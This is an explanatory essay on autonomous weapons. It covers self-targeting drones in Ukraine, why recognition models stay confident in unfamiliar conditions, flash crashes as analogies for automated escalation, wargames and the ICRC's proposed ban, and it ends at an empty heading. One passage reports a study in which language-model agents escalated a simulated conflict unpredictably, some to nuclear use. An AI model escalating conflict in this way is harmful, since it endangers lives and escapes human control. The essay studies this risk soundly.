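There is less evidence for this group. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but it described a Ukrainian kit, ZIR, that came close. ZIR is a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap, with a model that recognises infantry, tanks, artillery, lorries, minivans and civilian cars. Users can load a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone, which the drone can carry out without communication. ZIR's developer was still working towards full autonomy, and CSIS did not report any strikes from such missions.

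In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. That month Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mother drone" that could carry two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets by itself. The institute said it was unclear how autonomous such carrier drones were. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian developer said both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. By November 2026, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, Ukrainian intelligence was reporting Russian drones and cruise missiles that could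 find and choose their own targets.

Observers also describe the weapons differently. In March, Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) called those used in Ukraine "AI-assisted semi-autonomous". In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) stated that autonomous weapons were now reaching the battlefield there. Both descriptions are fair, since most of the drones are semi-autonomous and the best-documented exception dates from July.

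On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer's investigation for the New York Times found that Russian operators had sent the drone to that station and relied on its software to select the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to fly around a nearby building.

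Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone that flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas. The drone contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer held terrain images for navigation, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

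The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. The evidence that it chose its own target is weaker, because it depends on Ukrainian officials' reading of the code. Reporters photographed the computers from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the published account did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Sources also disagree about how widely Russia uses these drones. Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, three days before the strike, that Russia was already using them in the city in large numbers, whereas Kramer describes the system as experimental.

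Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Landmines also kill without anyone choosing the victim, so the claim can be true only of weapons that recognise their targets.

If the reconstruction is correct, the recognition software may not have made any mistake, because the drone hit a wall and the immediate failure was in navigation. Local officials say that Russia was deliberately aiming at pumps and propane tanks. If so, better recognition would only have made the attack on a working petrol station more effective. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

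### From pixels to an attack

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. The recognition model multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using weights that its developers set by training it on labelled pictures. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as wheels or a gun barrel. For each part of the picture that might contain an object, the model produces a raw value for every category it was trained to recognise.

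A standard formula turns the raw values into scores that add up to 100%:

score for category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(z) over all categories)

Suppose the raw values are 4 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "background". The scores are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Many detectors score each category separately, but they convert raw values in a similar way. The developers set a threshold for the score. A drone that selects its own targets attacks this object if the threshold is 90%, but flies on if it is 95%.

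The 93.6% compares "tank" only with the model's other categories, so it is not the probability that the object is a tank. A combine harvester might get the same score because it looks more like a tank than like a lorry. If strong sunlight sharpened every edge and doubled the raw values to 8, 2 and 0, the score for "tank" would rise to 99.7%, although the picture would contain no new evidence. Training corrects the model's scores on pictures like those in the training set, but on very different pictures the scores can be high or low for no good reason.

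Distribution shift is dangerous for a weapon because its model can remain confident in unfamiliar conditions, leading it to attack the wrong things. If the model's confidence fell, the weapon would mostly hold its fire. In 2021 the US Air Force disclosed that an experimental targeting program had reported high confidence despite low accuracy when it viewed targets from a new angle.

Weather, season, altitude and viewing angle change how a target looks on camera. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a study of heat-sensing cameras on drones, found large differences of this kind both within and between the datasets that researchers use. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which concerns cameras that detect drones, warns that detectors can perform substantially worse outside the conditions they were built for. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness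 and dense towns among the main difficulties in Ukraine. Training on simulated images adds another mismatch with real conditions, and a Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality.

Misleading cues in the training pictures are harder to notice. If most photographs of enemy lorries show them on muddy tracks, the model may learn to associate mud with enemy lorries. It would then do well in tests that use photographs from the same collection, but score a farmer's lorry on a muddy track too highly. ZIR's developers trained their model on openly available pictures, which were not collected to represent the places where the drones would fly.

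Both armies also try to cause recognition errors with inflatable tanks, false guns and camouflage. CSIS reports that these confuse recognition software, but also that AI can pick out some decoys that fool people. This may be because a model can learn to recognise last month's decoys and still fail on a new design. Wasting a drone on an inflatable tank costs an army money, but camouflage that makes a military vehicle look civilian can put civilians at risk, because developers may respond by making the model less strict about what it accepts as a target.

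### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether publicly available models could find people and vehicles in military footage. The researchers, from European defence companies and research institutes, used 3,316 frames from 80 new videos, filmed from the air in France and from the ground in Norway. The targets included Soviet-designed tanks and other armoured vehicles. The footage had never been public, so no model could have seen it in training. The researchers tested eight families of models, first as downloaded and then after further training on VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures of Chinese cities.

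They measured average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, but the score does not measure the share of attacks that would be correct.

On aerial images, the best model scored 18.7% without retraining, and the best retrained model scored 27.1%. Retraining also lowered the latter model's score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, meaning those no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. A distant vehicle seen from a drone can easily be that small.

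These scores understate what a military system could do. None of the models had been trained on military footage, and some lost marks because the box they drew around a tank left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. The test was too easy in another respect, because the researchers counted tanks, vans and cars as one category, "vehicle", so no model had to tell a military target from a civilian one. They also acknowledged that nobody has settled what "reasonable performance" means in military use, because it depends on the context.

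*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes four detectors trained to find cars in aerial pictures of Selwyn, New Zealand. When tested on pictures of Utah at the same resolution, their average precision ranged from 53% to 63%. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army's research laboratory and other institutions, then labelled Utah pictures only by whether they contained a car, used an image generator to produce artificial Utah scenes, and retrained the detectors on these. Average precision rose to between 69% and 75%.

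Even two peaceful places with ordinary cars differ enough to worsen recognition, though easily collected local data can recover part of the loss. No single confidence threshold worked best across the datasets tested, so an army that sets a threshold in one region can't assume it will suit another.

Choosing a better model beforehand is also difficult. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models performed better on their footage, but *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground vehicles, found that larger models did not consistently handle new places better. The ranking of the detectors also changed in new places, so the one that performs best in familiar places may not be the best one to deploy elsewhere.

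### The same detector in two places

The imagined weapon that mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a tank was nearly always right in a desert but wrong about half the time on a busy road. If the false-alarm rate is higher, a smaller change of surroundings can reduce reliability as much. Suppose a detector catches 95% of valid targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. An army uses it first against an enemy column near the front, where half the objects are valid targets, and then on a supply road further back, where one in 200 is.

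| | Enemy column | Supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 100 | 100 |
| Other objects | 100 | 19,900 |
| Valid targets attacked | 95 | 95 |
| Other objects attacked | 1 | 199 |
| Share of attacks that are correct | 99% | 32% |

A drone that explodes on impact attacks only the first object it identifies as a target, so about two-thirds of the drones sent to the road would hit something other than a real target. To make 99% of attacks there correct, the developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless objects to about one in 21,000. By the calculation used for bomblets, showing that the rate is that low would require testing the system on more than 60,000 harmless objects without a single error.

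One in 200 is not an extreme figure. When Fang and colleagues cut their Utah test pictures into squares 14 metres across, only about one square in 180 contained a car of any kind.

In practice, the error rates would change as well. If the move to the road also cut the detection rate to 60% and raised the false alarm rate to 3%, only about 9% of the attacks would be correct.

Ukraine's defence ministry reports that one of its AI tools finds 70% of the enemy equipment in battlefield video, taking 2.2 seconds per item, but gives no rate of false alarms. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell whether attacks based on the tool's detections would be nearly all correct or mostly wrong.

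### Remedies and what they cost

Limits on area and time, which also appear in the Geneva drafts, can raise the share of objects that are valid targets. An army could restrict self-targeting drones to the strip along the front that most civilians have left, or to a road during a night curfew. However, this makes the enemy's supplies safer everywhere else. The fixed-wing drones that Axe describes are useful because they reach far behind the front, where there is also more civilian traffic. A commander who wants to widen the zone needs recent information about who is using it, and getting that information may require the reconnaissance flights and radio links that autonomy was supposed to replace.

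Limits on the type of target work best for objects with no civilian counterpart, such as tanks and air-defence launchers. They work badly for lorries and worse for people, because a camera cannot show who owns a lorry and may not show that a soldier is surrendering. A picture in Axe's article shows one of the drones just before it hits a Russian van. If armies carry ammunition in vans, restricting autonomous attacks to armoured vehicles protects civilians but also rules out autonomous attacks on much of the enemy's transport.

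Developers can also program a drone to attack only when the recognition model's confidence score is above a threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold on the supply road cuts detection from 95% to 60% and false alarms from 1% to 0.02%. The drones would then attack 60 valid targets and about four other objects, so 94% of attacks would be correct, but 35 more enemy vehicles would get through. A stricter threshold helps only if the model's score is lower when it is wrong. To catch errors with high scores, developers need a separate check of whether the image resembles the training data, and that check can also fail.

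A cheap drone that abstains from attacking may lack the battery to return, and if it lands intact, the enemy can recover its computer. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and remained largely intact. The computer in the one that killed three people was not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators were able to examine its code. Encryption reduces this problem, and Ukrainian developers already use it, according to CSIS.

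Ukraine has invested more in retraining than in any other remedy. The defence ministry gives companies access to five million labelled frames from the battlefield, and developers prefer small models that they can retrain quickly. Both the Utah and European results support using local data. But the European test also shows that training for one view can worsen performance in another. Each new version therefore needs testing on the old conditions as well as the new ones, which makes it even harder to combine quick updates with thorough testing.

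Armies can also avoid the problem by keeping a pilot in control. Since 2024 both sides have used drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The Institute for the Study of War believes Russia adopted them partly because it did not want to wait for machine vision to mature. The pilot sees the target until impact and can steer the drone away. But each drone still needs its own pilot, whom the enemy can find and kill, and the Ukrainian armed forces are developing autonomous drones mainly to replace people at the front.

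## Automated systems that react to each other

When both sides in a conflict use automated weapons, the weapons respond to one another, but each side can test only its own. Suppose two countries send armed drone boats into a disputed strait. One navy programs its boats to answer an attack with 20% more fire than they receive, to deter further attacks. The other programs its boats to answer with 10% less, to reduce the fighting. Each exchange multiplies the firing by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. If an exchange takes two seconds, the firing grows about tenfold in a minute, before most officers would have worked out what was happening. If the second navy had chosen 20% less, the multiplier would have been 0.96, and the firing would have fallen by about 70% over the same minute.

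Neither navy could discover this by testing its own boats, which do exactly what their designers specified, because the outcome depends on the product of two numbers and each navy knows only one. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, because an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. Each navy can rehearse against a guess about the other's software, but the guess may be wrong, or out of date after the next update.

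Forces on the same side can provoke each other too. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar because it had locked on to his aircraft.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer unusually detailed evidence of rival automated systems reacting to each other, because exchanges record every order. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly investigated the crash of 6 May 2010. Their staff's findings, published that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), reconstruct the crash almost second by second.

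Share prices had already fallen about 4% that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding large positions, so at about 2:41 their programs began selling as well, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In the last 14 seconds before trading stopped, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By then, the E-mini's price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

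Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that runs the futures exchange, told a Senate committee that a final drop of 12.75 points, more than 1% of the price, took about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading at 2:45:28. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover.

The pause covered only the futures market. Many firms that traded individual shares had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too sharply. Each firm was being prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their levels moments before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

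Researchers have disputed how much the fund's program mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible" for that day's imbalance of orders. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined and that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If the trader did contribute, the crash resembles war more than a pure accident would, because he was exploiting how other people's software reacted.

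### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault in its trading system that no rival had triggered. According to the SEC's order against the firm, technicians had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

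Knight's staff were present throughout but did not know what was wrong. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The SEC also criticised the firm for checking that its existing controls worked as intended instead of asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

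### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons rests on the same delay between a failure and its correction. He calls the harm a weapon could do in that time its "damage potential". It depends on the warhead, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition, how far the weapon can travel and how quickly a person can intervene. A rough upper limit on the number of wrong attacks is:

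number of copies × the smaller of (shots carried) and (rate of fire × time until someone stops it)

He compares four weapons for attacking radars, two real and two imagined. All four could use the same sensor and recognition software, and so make the same mistakes.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time in the air | Possible wrong attacks before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator | About 4.5 minutes | One |
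| Harpy loitering munition | Weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Returning drone that asks for approval | Operator | Many hours | One |
| Returning drone that does not ask | Weapon | Many hours | As many as it has missiles |

The Harpy can hit only one target, but it searches for far longer and over a far larger area than the HARM, so it has more opportunity to find a wrong one. After a mistake, operators can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. If an air force sent out 50 drones of the last type, each with four missiles, and all had the same fault, they could attack up to 200 wrong targets.

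Scharre accepts that such a drone might make mistakes less often than a person. He worries that drones running identical software can all make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do because people err in different ways. Cheap attack drones like those in Ukraine each carry a single warhead, so the damage they could do depends mainly on how many an army launches before it notices a fault.

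### Perrow and his critics

Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory helps explain why the people in charge may be slow to step in. At Three Mile Island in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

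Each of these faults would have been easy to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and about 166 million groups of three. Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems, so he recommended weighing the worst accident a system could cause against what people would lose without it, and abandoning some systems.

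Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that groups that learn from near misses can keep such accidents very rare. Scharre gives the example of the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a strict safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified, compared with about 13 expected at the old rate.

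Better technology probably explains part of the improvement, but the record still shows a weakness in Perrow's theory. Anything with a risk above zero will fail eventually, so a government that knows accidents are unavoidable still does not know whether to expect one every month or every thousand years. The submarine programme shows that careful organisations can make accidents much rarer.

They would find this much harder with weapons that react to an enemy's weapons. SUBSAFE inspectors can examine the whole submarine, but nobody can inspect the enemy's weapons in an automated exchange, and the enemy is trying to make the opposing weapons fail. Scharre also doubts that many armed forces in many countries could match the standards of one small, highly trained community. Perrow's theory therefore seems to fit interacting weapons better than submarines, even if it can't predict how often such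 weapons will cause accidents.

### Wargames about machine-speed conflict

There is no known case of two countries' autonomous weapons escalating a conflict by themselves, so researchers have used wargames to study the possibility. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a wargame set in a future Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

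In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the researchers had wondered whether robots in a wargame might destroy only other robots, without anyone caring much. Instead, the conflict escalated until people in the game died, and the first deaths sharply raised tensions. She says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The report attributes some of this inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed.

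Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is risky because an opponent can see a warship with sailors aboard but not a software setting. A commander could therefore give up time to think without deterring anyone. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

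A single game can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. The machines in this game were imaginary, so their behaviour reflected what people thought such machines would do. To find out whether autonomy caused the escalation, researchers would need other groups to play the same crisis many times with crewed forces. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends repeated, controlled games for testing hypotheses. RAND called its report exploratory and asked for more games.

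CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled set of games from early 2023, in which researchers randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. The games tested how people respond to uncertainty about machines rather than how machines respond to each other. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* used AI agents in a simulated conflict. Agents based on all five language models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from the only model without training on human feedback. All five models are now old, and choosing a country's policy is a very different task from aiming a missile.

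More recent publications mostly argue about the danger rather than measure it. Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) lists four complications of using AI in decisions to go to war. The first is the displacement of human judgement, which could lead to unintended escalation. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about how far AI will transform deterrence. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, AI's effect will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to act during a few confusing minutes.

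### Could armed forces have a trading pause?

A "flash war", Scharre's term for a conflict that automated systems escalate beyond human control, would probably develop more slowly than the comparison with markets suggests. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second, but drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of weapons. Most such conflicts would probably take minutes or hours to escalate that far. However, the consequences, such as a sunk ship, would be much harder to reverse than the penny trades, which the exchanges cancelled. War also has no authority that can stop every side at once, as an exchange can halt all traders.

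Armed forces can still restrain themselves, as American commanders did in 2003 when they kept Patriot launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. In the example of the drone boats, a navy that answers with 20% less fire than it receives can stop the escalation even if its opponent answers with 20% more. But if the opponent answers with twice as much, the navy has to answer with less than half of what it receives, which a commander under attack may refuse to do.

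Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a wargame in which American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft met in the South China Sea. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China rejected or broke them. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway, and would at least not add to the confusion.

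A weapon could also have an automatic limit like the one on the futures exchange. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a rule that halts trading when the price moves too far within a set time. A drone could stop after one attack until a person restarted it. For the 50 drones with four missiles each, this would cut the largest possible number of wrong attacks from 200 to 50. A limit shared by the whole fleet could lower that number further, but the drones would need radio links, which the enemy may jam.

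Such a limit would be dangerous in missile defence, because an enemy could send a decoy to trigger the pause and then fire the real missile. False alarms would also do more harm in war, because an army under attack could not tolerate as many pauses as a market can. After the 2010 crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares, and on one day in August 2015 there were more than 1,000 of them.

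Scharre prefers to have a person approve each attack, which he compares to a circuit breaker because it keeps one mistake from leading straight to the next. He cites C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as a model. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator then checks each target. Human approval works only if the operator has enough time and information, but armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where jamming cuts off communication with the operator.

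Designers must therefore decide what a weapon may do when it loses contact. Under Scharre's "fail-safe" option, it attacks only targets that a person has already approved. Under "fail-dangerous" it may also defend itself, and under "fail-deadly" it may look for new targets. Even self-defence is risky, because two drones that were both allowed it could start a battle if either one misread the other's radar or manoeuvres as an attack.

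Enemies could instead agree to halt their weapons and talk, but they would have to trust each other during a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could have asked Washington over the hotline, but Scharre notes that they would have had little reason to believe the answer. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. A country can build pauses into its own weapons without the enemy's agreement, which can give its officers time for this kind of judgement. But the enemy cannot see those pauses, so they may do little to make the enemy slow down too.

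## The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The ICRC has urged governments since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but at first it left open whether these should be binding law, policy or shared good practice. On 12 May 2021, it called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest (ICRC, 2021). The first ban would apply to weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC gave its current legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and revised that December.

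The ban covers both design and use. Armies could not have a weapon whose effects are unforeseeable in every normal use, and commanders could not use an otherwise acceptable weapon in a place where its effects are unforeseeable. Users would have to understand what could make the sensors and target profile fail, and how the weapon reacts to jamming or deception. They would also have to be able to explain a strike afterwards, so that investigators can hold someone responsible for it.

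The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so the ban cannot require users to predict a weapon's effects perfectly. The standard in the 2025 paper is that users should be able to predict them with "a reasonable degree of certainty".

### The legal argument

The ICRC's argument has four steps:

1. The law of armed conflict places duties on people, not on machines.
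2. Before attacking, those people must judge whether the attack will comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
3. They can make that judgement only if they can foresee the weapon's effects.
4. Nobody can therefore lawfully use a weapon whose effects its user cannot foresee.

Almost nobody disputes that the duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I addresses several of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States also said in a 2019 paper to the Geneva talks, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, that these rules impose no duties on machines.

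The duty to judge an attack beforehand is also existing law, but governments disagree about what counts as an attack. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. It compares activation to laying a mine, to which the 1996 mine protocol applies several rules on attacks. The ICRC also treats each target the weapon engages as a separate attack, so a commander who launches a drone with four missiles would have to assess up to four attacks in advance. The United States replies that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one.

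No treaty states that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects. The ICRC infers this from the other rules, and the inference is strong because proportionality in particular depends on forecasts. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, reviewed governments' positions and consulted 27 legal experts in Stockholm. They found broad agreement that users must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects to a reasonable extent, and they found that the law does not require certainty.

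Existing law therefore already forbids the use of the most unpredictable weapons. The United States accepts that a weapon that randomly attacked civilian objects instead of its intended targets would appear to be unlawful. The experts in Stockholm thought the same of one that attacked everything that moved. *Rethinking Meaningful Human Control* (2020) cites a precedent from 1996, when the International Court of Justice advised that nuclear weapons were "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules against indiscriminate harm and unnecessary suffering, because nobody can contain their destructive force in space or time. But the court did not find that their use would be unlawful in every circumstance.

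Existing law thus requires some predictability but does not say how much. According to Bruun and colleagues, governments and experts broadly agree that an unintended engagement is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker took enough care. A weapon whose errors nobody can foresee could therefore cause many accidents for which nobody is to blame. The ICRC's proposed ban would reduce this problem by making it unlawful to use such a weapon.

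Writing the ban into a treaty would be new policy. Making explanation a separate condition, banning the targeting of people, and most of the limits on other weapons also go beyond the wording of the existing rules. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the advocacy group Article 36, similarly describes the 2021 position as partly a clarification of existing rules and partly a response to ethical concerns.

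### Three weapons under the test

A warship on the open sea might switch its defensive gun to automatic mode, so that it fires at anything flying low and fast towards the ship. The officer in charge does not know which missile will come, or when, but nearly everything that could fit the profile is a lawful target, there are no civilians nearby, and an operator can switch the gun off. The proposed ban would not cover this gun, because an officer does not need to know which object will trigger a strike, as long as the officer knows what kinds of object could do so and may lawfully attack all of them. The United States reaches the same conclusion about systems that protect a vehicle by shooting down incoming rockets. The answer could change if the ship were in port beside a busy airport, because the officer would have to consider airliners and where stray rounds might land.

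Suppose an army sends a munition to spend two hours searching a city for troop carriers. The ICRC says this would be an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or did not know what else could trigger them. The army could still lawfully own the munition, because its effects might be foreseeable over an empty desert.

The problem would remain even if the munition recognised tanks perfectly and attacked nothing else. Suppose there are ten tanks in the city. Nine are in deserted yards, and one is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill 40 civilians. If the munition is equally likely to strike any of them, it will kill four civilians on average. A commander might consider four deaths proportionate to destroying a tank, but not 40. The attack is still unlawful by the ICRC's standard, because every foreseeable strike must comply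 with the law and the one beside the flats would not. The problem here is proportionality, since the commander can predict the effects well. In practice the tanks would also move during the two hours, and the commander might not know that one had stopped beside the flats.

A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is the hardest of the three to defend. The ICRC has argued since 2019 that such a weapon would be unlawful, and in its 2025 paper it considers the weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature. It also says that states must carry out a new legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, which they can hardly do during a mission. Some experts in Stockholm agreed, but a few thought that learning could make a weapon more reliable if testers had examined the learning process before deployment.

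Their argument is most convincing when the learning is narrow. A drone that learned only to rule out decoys could not attack anything the commander had not considered, whereas one that could add new kinds of target might. The ICRC does not clearly distinguish between these cases. In some passages it singles out software that changes during an attack, but its final recommendations describe weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. The broader description could cover the self-targeting drones in Ukraine and Russia even if their software did not change during flight.

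### A ban without a number

The ICRC gives no figure for how predictable a weapon must be to count as "sufficiently" predictable. Honest reviewers could therefore disagree about the same test results, and a government acting in bad faith could approve any weapon it wanted. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the lack of a standard may be the greatest barrier to declaring a weapon indiscriminate by nature on the grounds that it is unpredictable. Several of their experts added that the acceptable amount of unpredictability depends on the context, which makes it difficult to condemn a weapon without considering a specific use.

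The usual reply is that the law of armed conflict already depends on words without numbers, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. A single figure would also suit few situations, since the share of mistaken attacks depends heavily on the surroundings. Reviewers can instead ask what the user knows about the weapon. The experts in Stockholm thought that a user should know what kinds of people or objects the weapon could attack, what would influence whether and when it attacked, and how the surroundings could affect it. They thought the user should also know how and when to intervene, what affects whether an attack is legal, and how the weapon might malfunction or misidentify a target. A commander who can't say what else the weapon might misidentify as a tank would fail this test.

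This reply works better for commanders than for developers. A commander judges one attack in a known place, but a company has to decide whether to spend years developing a weapon before anyone knows where an army will use it.

### What the ban would add to existing law

The United States told the Geneva talks in 2019 that existing law provides a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. States already may not use indiscriminate weapons, and banning any other weapon would take away one that could be used lawfully and might protect civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that the principle of distinction mainly regulates attacks rather than weapons, so the right response to a limited weapon is usually to restrict where commanders use it.

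The ICRC agrees that rigorous legal reviews should already stop unacceptable weapons and impose many of the limits it wants. But each government reviews its own weapons, and governments interpret the law differently. The duty to conduct reviews under Additional Protocol I also binds only the states that have joined it. A treaty could give all its members the same interpretation. Landmines are a precedent, because governments added special restrictions on them in 1980 and 1996 even though general rules against indiscriminate attacks already applied. Most governments still found these restrictions inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

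The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies start using a weapon, as with exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that select their own targets.

The ICRC's answers to these two objections are hard to reconcile. It wants a treaty to provide clarity, but the word "sufficiently" would leave governments with much the same disagreement as before. The ban would add the most if the treaty also specified what a user must know, or required governments to show one another how they had reached their decisions.

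### Unpredictable people

Soldiers panic, get tired, want revenge and disobey orders. The crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate data about an airliner and still shot it down. If the law allows governments to send soldiers into battle despite these failings, it seems odd to hold a machine that can't panic to a higher standard. In 2019 the United States made a similar comparison about software that advises an operator, suggesting that relying on it could be reasonable if it rarely mistook civilian objects for targets and did so less often than a person would.

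The ICRC replied in 2021 that this is the wrong comparison, because people are responsible for the attack in both cases. The ICRC would instead compare people who choose the specific targets of their weapons with people who do not. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a soldier has legal duties, can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial, so sending a soldier adds another responsible person.

This is a good answer about responsibility, but it does not settle which choice would harm fewer civilians. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, but it bases this on reasoning about how they work, not on data. The human errors a particular weapon prevents might outnumber the errors it introduces. To find out, testers would have to measure its performance in conditions like those in which an army would use it.

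### Predictability and average harm

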